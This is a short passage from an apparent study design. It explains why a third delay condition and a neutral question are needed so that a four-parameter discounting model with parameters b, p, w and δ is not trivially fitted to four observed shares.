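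Without the third delay, the study would have four shares (clean, undisclosed, and disclosed with each of two dates) and four unknowns (b, p, w and δ). The model could then match almost any plausible set of results exactly, so a good fit would not be evidence for its assumptions. The third delay tests the shape of discounting, and the neutral question gives a second estimate of p to check the first against.
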